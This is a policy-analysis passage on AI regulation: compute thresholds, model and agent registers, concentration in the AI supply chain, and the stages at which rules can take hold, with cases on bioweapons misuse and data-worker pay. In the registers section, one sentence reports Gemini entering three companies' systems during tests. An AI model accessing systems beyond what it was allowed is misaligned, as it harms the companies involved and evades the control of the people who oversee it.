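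The answer also depends on the level of performance. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Hernandez and Brown's estimate could vary about tenfold depending on whether they chose an easy or a difficult target. Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those runs were tiny, but if the pattern holds at larger scales, developers with little compute will gain less than the average rate suggests.

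Distillation has the opposite effect because it helps small developers. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute.

Epoch AI's article includes a guess that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of only threefold to fourfold a year, although one is based on the price of running models. At the tenfold rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in a year. Even at the twofold rate, the same drop would take only 3.3 years, so lawmakers who want a threshold to keep covering the same ability will have to revise it often.

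### Whether firm size is a better guide

A company's spending can reveal growth that the size of its final training run does not. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. A regulator that tracked the company's spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would have seen this increase, but one that tracked only the training compute of its flagship model might have thought OpenAI was slowing down.

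A model built on a small budget can still be capable. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks and credits careful data preparation. These results do not show that OLMo equals Grok 4 at every task, but a rule based on company size could miss such a model.

Falling compute requirements also make it cheaper to repeat what a large developer has done. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the same ability will cost about $10 million after 1.3 years and $1 million after 2.6, even if chips get no cheaper. A spending threshold of $1 billion might cover the first company to develop the ability but would exempt most of the companies that develop it later.

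### How far open-weight models lag behind

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how soon others catch up with the frontier. In a finding about models that can run on a personal computer, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". Stanford HAI describes open-weight models as more competitive than ever.

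Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how quickly the compute requirement can fall. Its open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took roughly a tenth of the training compute, yet outperformed it on the tests MIRI compared. The newer model could reason before answering, so higher compute use at inference offset some of the saving in training. Followers may also be further behind the frontier in real work than benchmarks suggest.

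A lag of less than a year is short compared with the timetables in the frontier laws. Suppose a large developer discovers in January that its new model can break into well-defended computers, and releases it that month. A quarterly risk summary might reach the state by April, but an annual audit might not finish until December. With a ten-month lag, anyone could download a comparable model in November.

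Monitoring only the largest spenders can therefore give software companies a few months' warning to fix weaknesses before more attackers gain the ability. It cannot keep the ability scarce once a smaller developer publishes a model that has it. The warning would be longer if the developer had to report the discovery while the model was still internal.

### The case for imperfect proxies

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but considers it the best available first filter. Under this approach, a model above the threshold triggers a notification and tests, and the results help decide which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

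Suppose 30 models exceed a threshold that triggers testing, and the tests find that three are dangerous. The developers of the other 27 have paid for tests they did not need, but nobody has banned their models. Using the threshold only to trigger testing is therefore a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. It does not help with a fourth dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody tests.

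Regulators can revise the threshold to reduce such misses, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on what they want it to cover. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a regulator that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to raise its threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years to keep covering only the largest runs. To keep covering one particular ability, it would have to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10²⁴ over the same period if the compute needed for that ability fell sixfold a year. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 900, so a law that tells regulators to update the threshold also needs to specify what it should cover.

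Lowering the compute threshold would also bring in models that are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Model counts* includes only notable, publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. At 10²³ FLOP, far below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times higher than the paper's projections.

Another option is to define frontier AI by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The standard rises automatically as the best models improve. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, the highest score from a year earlier in Ho and colleagues' selected list was 1.81, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With that score as the threshold, the small model o1-mini (2.16) would have qualified easily and GPT-4o (1.77) would have narrowly missed.

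A gap of 0.04 is too small to be a strong basis for a legal rule. Someone must also test a model before a performance rule can apply, and a developer may prefer not to. A regulator could use compute or company spending to decide which developers must run the tests, and base any stricter duties on the results. Caputo would also have regulators monitor data, inference compute and new training methods, which would require more technical staff.

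### Registers of models and agents

A filter works only on models the regulator knows about. Regulators could require developers to record each model in a register, with its version, training compute, owner and any earlier model used to build it. The EU already requires notification of models above its upper threshold, and New York requires large developers to declare their owners.

The link to earlier models would be especially useful. Suppose one company distils a model from a larger one, a second fine-tunes the result, and a hospital uses the fine-tuned version. If a researcher finds a hidden fault in the original, the regulator could follow the entries to the other two models and warn their developers. The regulator would still have to test both models, because they may not have inherited the fault.

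Developers would supply the entries themselves, so a register would need spot checks against cloud records or the models' behaviour. It would also need its own threshold, because registering every small modification would make the important entries hard to find. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023.

Registering agents would let an outsider identify who is responsible for an agent's actions. One company may run thousands of agents for a few minutes each, so it would make more sense to register the company and give its agents a digital credential that websites could check. The credential would identify the company but would not measure how well its agents behave.

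Criminals would probably not register, or would steal someone else's credential. Ansari also warns that a deployer may lie about which model it is running, and that a user may spread activity across many accounts. A website could refuse agents without a credential, but it would first have to distinguish them from human visitors.

The system would work better for accidents during legitimate tests. If Gemini had presented a valid credential when it entered three companies' systems in May 2026, those companies could have found Google's name in their own logs.

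## Intervention points: where a rule can take hold and what it reaches

A regulator that wants to prevent computer break-ins has to choose where in the AI supply chain to act. It could act upstream, on the few companies that make chips and rent out computing power, or downstream, on the many businesses and people who use AI.

People who favour acting upstream point out that one order to one supplier can affect thousands of products. The usual reply is that such an order hits harmless products along with dangerous ones. Curl and Rozenshtein accept both points and think upstream rules suit harms that an official can recognise without knowing the circumstances, such as the generation of child sexual abuse material, while downstream rules suit harms that depend on circumstances. For instance, a fake video of a politician may be deception or satire, depending on how someone distributes it and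 how viewers understand it.

Many harms fall between these two. A model that can discuss viruses in detail might help one person develop a vaccine and another a weapon.

The number of parties also affects enforcement. An agency that can carry out 100 inspections a year could visit each of five cloud companies 20 times a year, but it would need a century to visit 10,000 businesses once each. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime that found a high chance of punishment deters people more than a severe penalty. A modest fine might therefore be enough to deter the cloud companies, while the businesses might ignore a large one.

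### How Cen and colleagues built their map

Cen and colleagues provide some evidence on how many parties there are at each level. They built their map of 4,520 organisations in three steps:

1. They chose 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI. For each provider, their software searched Google for news of partnerships, investments and other deals, one month at a time from November 2022 to October 2026.
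2. A language model extracted every relationship between two organisations from the resulting pages, along with its type, direction and status. It processed each page twice.
3. They merged different names for the same organisation, dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, and counted repeated reports of the same link in the same month only once.

More than 13,000 documents yielded 100,079 relationships, which this filtering reduced to 37,472 links. The researchers then reviewed 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. They fully confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status, and could not verify the other four, in some cases because the source page had disappeared.

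### Concentration in compute, models and data

To measure how far a few companies dominate each layer, Cen and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Economists normally calculate it from market shares, but here *s* is each company's share of the links:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four companies each hold a quarter of the links, the HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one holds 70 per cent and the other three hold 10 per cent each, it rises to 0.52. The reciprocal, 1 ÷ HHI, is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI, which is 4 in the first example and about 1.9 in the second.

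The results below cover only established links between companies, which is why the total is lower than 4,520:

| Layer | Companies | HHI | 1 ÷ HHI | Links held by the top tenth of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 | 85.5 per cent |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 | 84.6 per cent |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 | 71.1 per cent |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 | 80.0 per cent |

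Compute is the most concentrated layer by this index, as advocates of upstream rules would expect, but the layers differ in the number of companies they contain. If every company in a layer had an equal share, the HHI would be 1 divided by the number of companies. The actual HHI is about 40 times that level for compute, 44 times for models and 15 times for data. Adjusted for the number of companies, models are therefore about as concentrated as compute, while data is more dispersed. A regulator could reach most of the recorded activity in either compute or models through a fairly small number of companies.

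These figures probably understate how much power the largest suppliers have, because they count links instead of sales. NVIDIA's share of the AI chip design market is usually estimated at 80 per cent or more, which alone would give that market an HHI of at least 0.64, about 12 times the figure for compute and hardware. The map also includes buyers, which spreads the shares more widely. Cen and colleagues agree that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

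They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The top tenth's share of the links has grown since the end of 2023, and so has the Gini coefficient, another measure of inequality. The reciprocal of the HHI has risen too, which by their definition means less concentration. Both trends are possible if many small companies join the network, because the top tenth then includes more companies and can hold a larger combined share even as each leading company's share shrinks.

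The map also relies on public sources, mostly in English, so it misses secret deals and probably many links between Chinese companies. The search started from 36 model providers, which makes those providers look more central than they would in a search that started from chip makers or labelling contractors. About 80 per cent of the links rest on a single document. Where a link has several documents, they may conflict. In February 2026, for example, one report put NVIDIA's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and another at about $20 billion.

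### The most connected and the most upstream

Google has the most connections on the map, with 1,345, followed by NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). But OpenAI ranks first if connections to other well-connected organisations count for more, and NVIDIA ranks first by the number of organisations within two steps downstream, with 1,817.

None of these five is among the six most upstream organisations. Cen and colleagues ranked the organisations using SpringRank, which places suppliers above the organisations they supply and can handle loops. TSMC came first, followed by Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom, all of which supply chips or computing. Governments and large business customers, including US federal agencies, Uber and Salesforce, ranked lowest.

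Neither ranking is a list of chokepoints. A company can be far upstream and still be easy to replace. For example, a customer of GMI Cloud could rent similar chips from another cloud company. ASML, which has no rival in extreme ultraviolet lithography, is not among the top six. The ranking leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 links, and a company that sells costly machines to a handful of customers may not have that many. To identify a chokepoint, a government would have to find out what customers could do if a supplier stopped selling, which cannot be determined from the number of links.

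### Companies active in several layers

Cen and colleagues also divided the network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another. They then counted how many organisations outside its own cluster each company was linked to. Five companies were in the top ten for compute, data and models alike:

| Company | Compute and hardware | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 46 | 67 | 177 |
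| Meta | 26 | 28 | 104 |
| Microsoft | 46 | 34 | 71 |
| NVIDIA | 165 | 13 | 93 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 40 | 213 |

A rule written for one layer of the supply chain will often apply to a company with interests in another. If a law required cloud providers to inspect large training runs, Google and Microsoft would be inspecting the work of rival developers. This would raise the risk of exposing trade secrets, so a legislature might limit what providers can see or have them send encrypted records straight to a regulator.

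Investments create similar conflicts, because a supplier that has to check its customers may partly own one of them. NVIDIA has invested in the developer xAI, which trains models on NVIDIA's chips. In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI for a stake of about 11 per cent and an advisory role in its strategy.

Curl and Rozenshtein recommend regulating companies by the role they play. Google, for example, is a cloud provider, a data supplier through YouTube, a model developer, and a deployer through its Gemini products. It would have separate duties in each role, while a smaller company with only one role would have only that role's duties. This is fair to specialists, but it could leave four regulators each examining only one part of Google's AI business. Regulators can more easily catch a danger that involves two roles, such as Google's cloud division failing to report a training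 run by Google's own laboratory, if at least one rule covers the whole company.

### Seven stages from chips to users

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven stages and advise lawmakers to decide which harm they want to prevent before choosing a stage to regulate. Colorado's law on automated decisions concerns bias and California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, although journalists have described both as landmark AI legislation. A legislature that copied either law to deal with the other's problem would regulate the wrong companies.

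The first three rows of the table below summarise their assessment of each stage. The other four apply their general points about context and enforcement.

| Stage | Gains from acting there | Costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip designers and manufacturers | Very few companies; works even if the final user is abroad or anonymous | Limits medical research as much as weapons work; encourages buyers to find other suppliers |
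| 2. Cloud providers | They already measure use and can cut a customer off at once; the largest are American | Customers may move abroad; officials could use the power against companies they dislike |
| 3. Data suppliers | Can correct a fault before it spreads to many models; privacy law already applies | Suppliers are hard to define and can move abroad |
| 4. Model developers | Can test a model once and add safeguards for every customer | See little of how customers use the model; cannot recall published weights |
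| 5. Application deployers | Know the purpose and often the user; can block one use and allow the rest | Numerous, and often short of money or expertise |
| 6. Platforms that distribute AI products or their output | Can remove harmful material that others made | Must judge context at great scale; copies survive elsewhere |
| 7. End users | The penalty falls on the person who chose to do harm | May be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay |

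Stages 1 and 2 both concern compute, but rules take effect at different speeds in each. A new export control on chips takes time to disrupt a buyer's business, whereas a cloud provider can close an account as quickly as a bank can freeze one. An American legislature can also regulate the largest cloud companies directly, while much of the chip supply chain is in other countries.

Controls at both stages may become less effective the more governments use them, because they encourage rival suppliers and give developers with few chips a reason to use those chips more efficiently. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be an unintended result of limits on its access to compute.

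Relying on a chokepoint also has political drawbacks. A government that controls an industry through one company may hesitate to encourage competitors, because each new one gives buyers a way around the control. That company may also gain enough influence to weaken the rules. Industries with many companies avoid some of this danger, and their developers can catch one another's mistakes. But these industries are harder to supervise, and competition may push developers to spend less on safety.

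Curl and Rozenshtein would have lawmakers ask, for any stage, whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is large enough to matter. They warn that an unenforceable rule can be worse than none because it burdens companies that obey, gives the public a false sense of safety, and leaves the worst offenders alone.

### How a rule at one stage affects the others

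A rule can also change what companies do at stages it does not mention. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of one AI provider and two competing firms that build on its technology. The paper's example is AI legal assistants, which Harvey and Thomson Reuters have built by fine-tuning OpenAI's models.

The model works in four steps:

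1. The provider sets a price for fine-tuning, per unit of data, and a price for inference, per query.
2. Each firm decides how much data to use for fine-tuning. More data makes its product better, but the provider's compute costs and the firm's costs of preparing data rise with the square of the amount.
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their own prices.
4. Consumers buy.

Demand for the first firm's product is:

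d₁ = 1 − p₁ − a(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + b(q₁ − q₂)

Here *p* is the price of a firm's product and *q* is its quality. The number *a* measures how strongly customers respond to a difference in price between the two products, and *b* measures how strongly they respond to a difference in quality. A law that made prices easier to compare would raise *a*, and a ban on exaggerated claims about AI products would raise *b* because customers could tell more easily which product was better.

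The main measure used to judge policies was consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay. When the two firms are identical, consumer surplus is (1 + *q* − *p*)², where *q* is quality and *p* is price. Suppose quality is 2 and the price is 1, which gives a surplus of 4. A price-comparison law then pushes the price down to 0.8. The firms earn less from each customer, so they spend less on fine-tuning, and quality falls to 1.7. The surplus drops to 1.9², or 3.61, leaving consumers about 10 per cent worse off even though they pay a fifth less. If quality had fallen only to 1.9, the surplus would have risen to 4.41.

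Qian and colleagues found that stronger price competition helps consumers only when the costs of compute or data preparation are high. Firms then already have less incentive to fine-tune, so competition that lowers prices reduces fine-tuning by less. The provider also charges less for fine-tuning, which partly offsets the loss of quality.

Subsidies for compute, which several Chinese cities offer, work best in the opposite conditions. Beijing's programme is worth 100 million yuan a year and can cover up to 30 per cent of a firm's computing costs. In the model, a subsidy always benefits consumers, because the provider lowers its fine-tuning price and the firms improve their products. The benefit exceeds the public cost only when compute and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy is not too generous. As chips become cheaper, a government might therefore need to rely less on price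 competition and more on subsidies. (One paragraph of the paper gives the reverse advice, which contradicts its own formal results.)

In the model, stronger competition on quality always helps consumers. It also raises the provider's profits but lowers the two firms' profits, so they might oppose it. Price competition and subsidies can sometimes benefit all three groups.

The analysis shows how an upstream subsidy can improve a lawyer's software, and how a consumer law for legal software can change what a model provider charges. These results are proofs about a simplified market, not measurements of a real one. The market has only one provider, so the two firms cannot switch to a rival or download an open-weight model. The analysis also leaves out safety. It always counts more fine-tuning as an improvement, although fine-tuning can be used to remove a model's safeguards, and it omits harm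 to people who did not buy the product.

### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose someone wants an AI model's help in making a biological weapon. A legislature could intervene at any of the seven stages:

| Stage | What a law could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips | Licences for exports of advanced chips | Models trained lawfully; small models that need few chips |
| 2. Cloud | Identity checks on customers; reports of large training runs | A few dangerous questions among millions of ordinary ones; developers with their own data centres |
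| 3. Data | Removal of the most dangerous laboratory methods from training sets | Other copies of the same material; anyone who adds it back by fine-tuning |
| 4. Developers | Tests for this ability before release; refusal of dangerous requests; protection of the weights | Developers below the law's threshold; published models whose safeguards someone has removed |
| 5. Deployers | Identity checks for users of advanced biology tools | People who run their own copy of a model |
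| 6. Platforms | Removal of a dangerous model from model-sharing sites | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| 7. Users | Criminal penalties for trying to make a weapon | Anyone the police do not find in time |

Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where a harm is hard to reverse, which counts against relying on stage 7. Rules at stages 1 and 2 would be too blunt on their own, because a laboratory designing a vaccine may need the same chips as one designing a weapon. Stage 4 looks best for a model that customers can use only through the developer's service, because tests and safeguards at that stage come before release and cover every product built on the model.

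Rules at several stages can support one another, but they protect less when a user can avoid them all in the same way. Suppose a cloud provider's checks, a developer's safeguards and a deployer's identity checks would each stop 80 per cent of attempts at misuse. If they failed independently, only 0.8 per cent of attempts (0.2³) would get past all three. But someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own chips avoids all three. The decision to publish the weights is therefore the last point at which a rule about the model can reliably reach everyone who might use it.

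After publication, the most useful measures may lie outside the AI supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, and their examples for biological threats include better ventilation in buildings and faster vaccine development. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, and they do not require identifying which model an attacker used.

### An underpaid data worker

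Curl and Rozenshtein exclude harms that arise from making AI, but their stages are useful for analysing those harms too. A worker in Nairobi, for example, may earn less than $2 an hour rating a chatbot's answers for a contractor.

A chip maker has no contact with this worker, and a cloud provider's records would not show her wages. A hospital that uses the finished chatbot could ask how the developer treats data workers, but it could rarely check the answer because it is several contracts away from her. The firms at stages 3 and 4 are much closer to her. The contractor, a data supplier at stage 3, sets her pay and keeps the payroll, so a labour inspector could order it to pay more. The developer at stage 4 decides how much to pay the contractor, and due diligence law could require it to ask how much of that money reaches the worker.

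A rule that covers only the contractor or only the developer might fail. A contractor that had to raise wages could lose the work to a cheaper competitor in another country. A developer could pay its contractor more without raising workers' wages, as the gap between the hourly rate Sama charged OpenAI and what it paid its workers suggests. The law would need to cover both the price the developer pays and the wage the contractor pays.

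The number of companies involved may be manageable. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a source that describes Scale AI and Surge AI as the two dominant suppliers of expert training data to roughly a dozen frontier laboratories. There are many more subcontractors and individual workers, and an inspector would still need the contractors' records to find them.

Timing matters less for a rule on pay than for a rule on weapons, because an inspector who discovers a year late that a worker was underpaid can still order the contractor to make up the difference. Back pay will not cure a psychological injury caused by the work, so limits on exposure to disturbing material have to apply from the first day.
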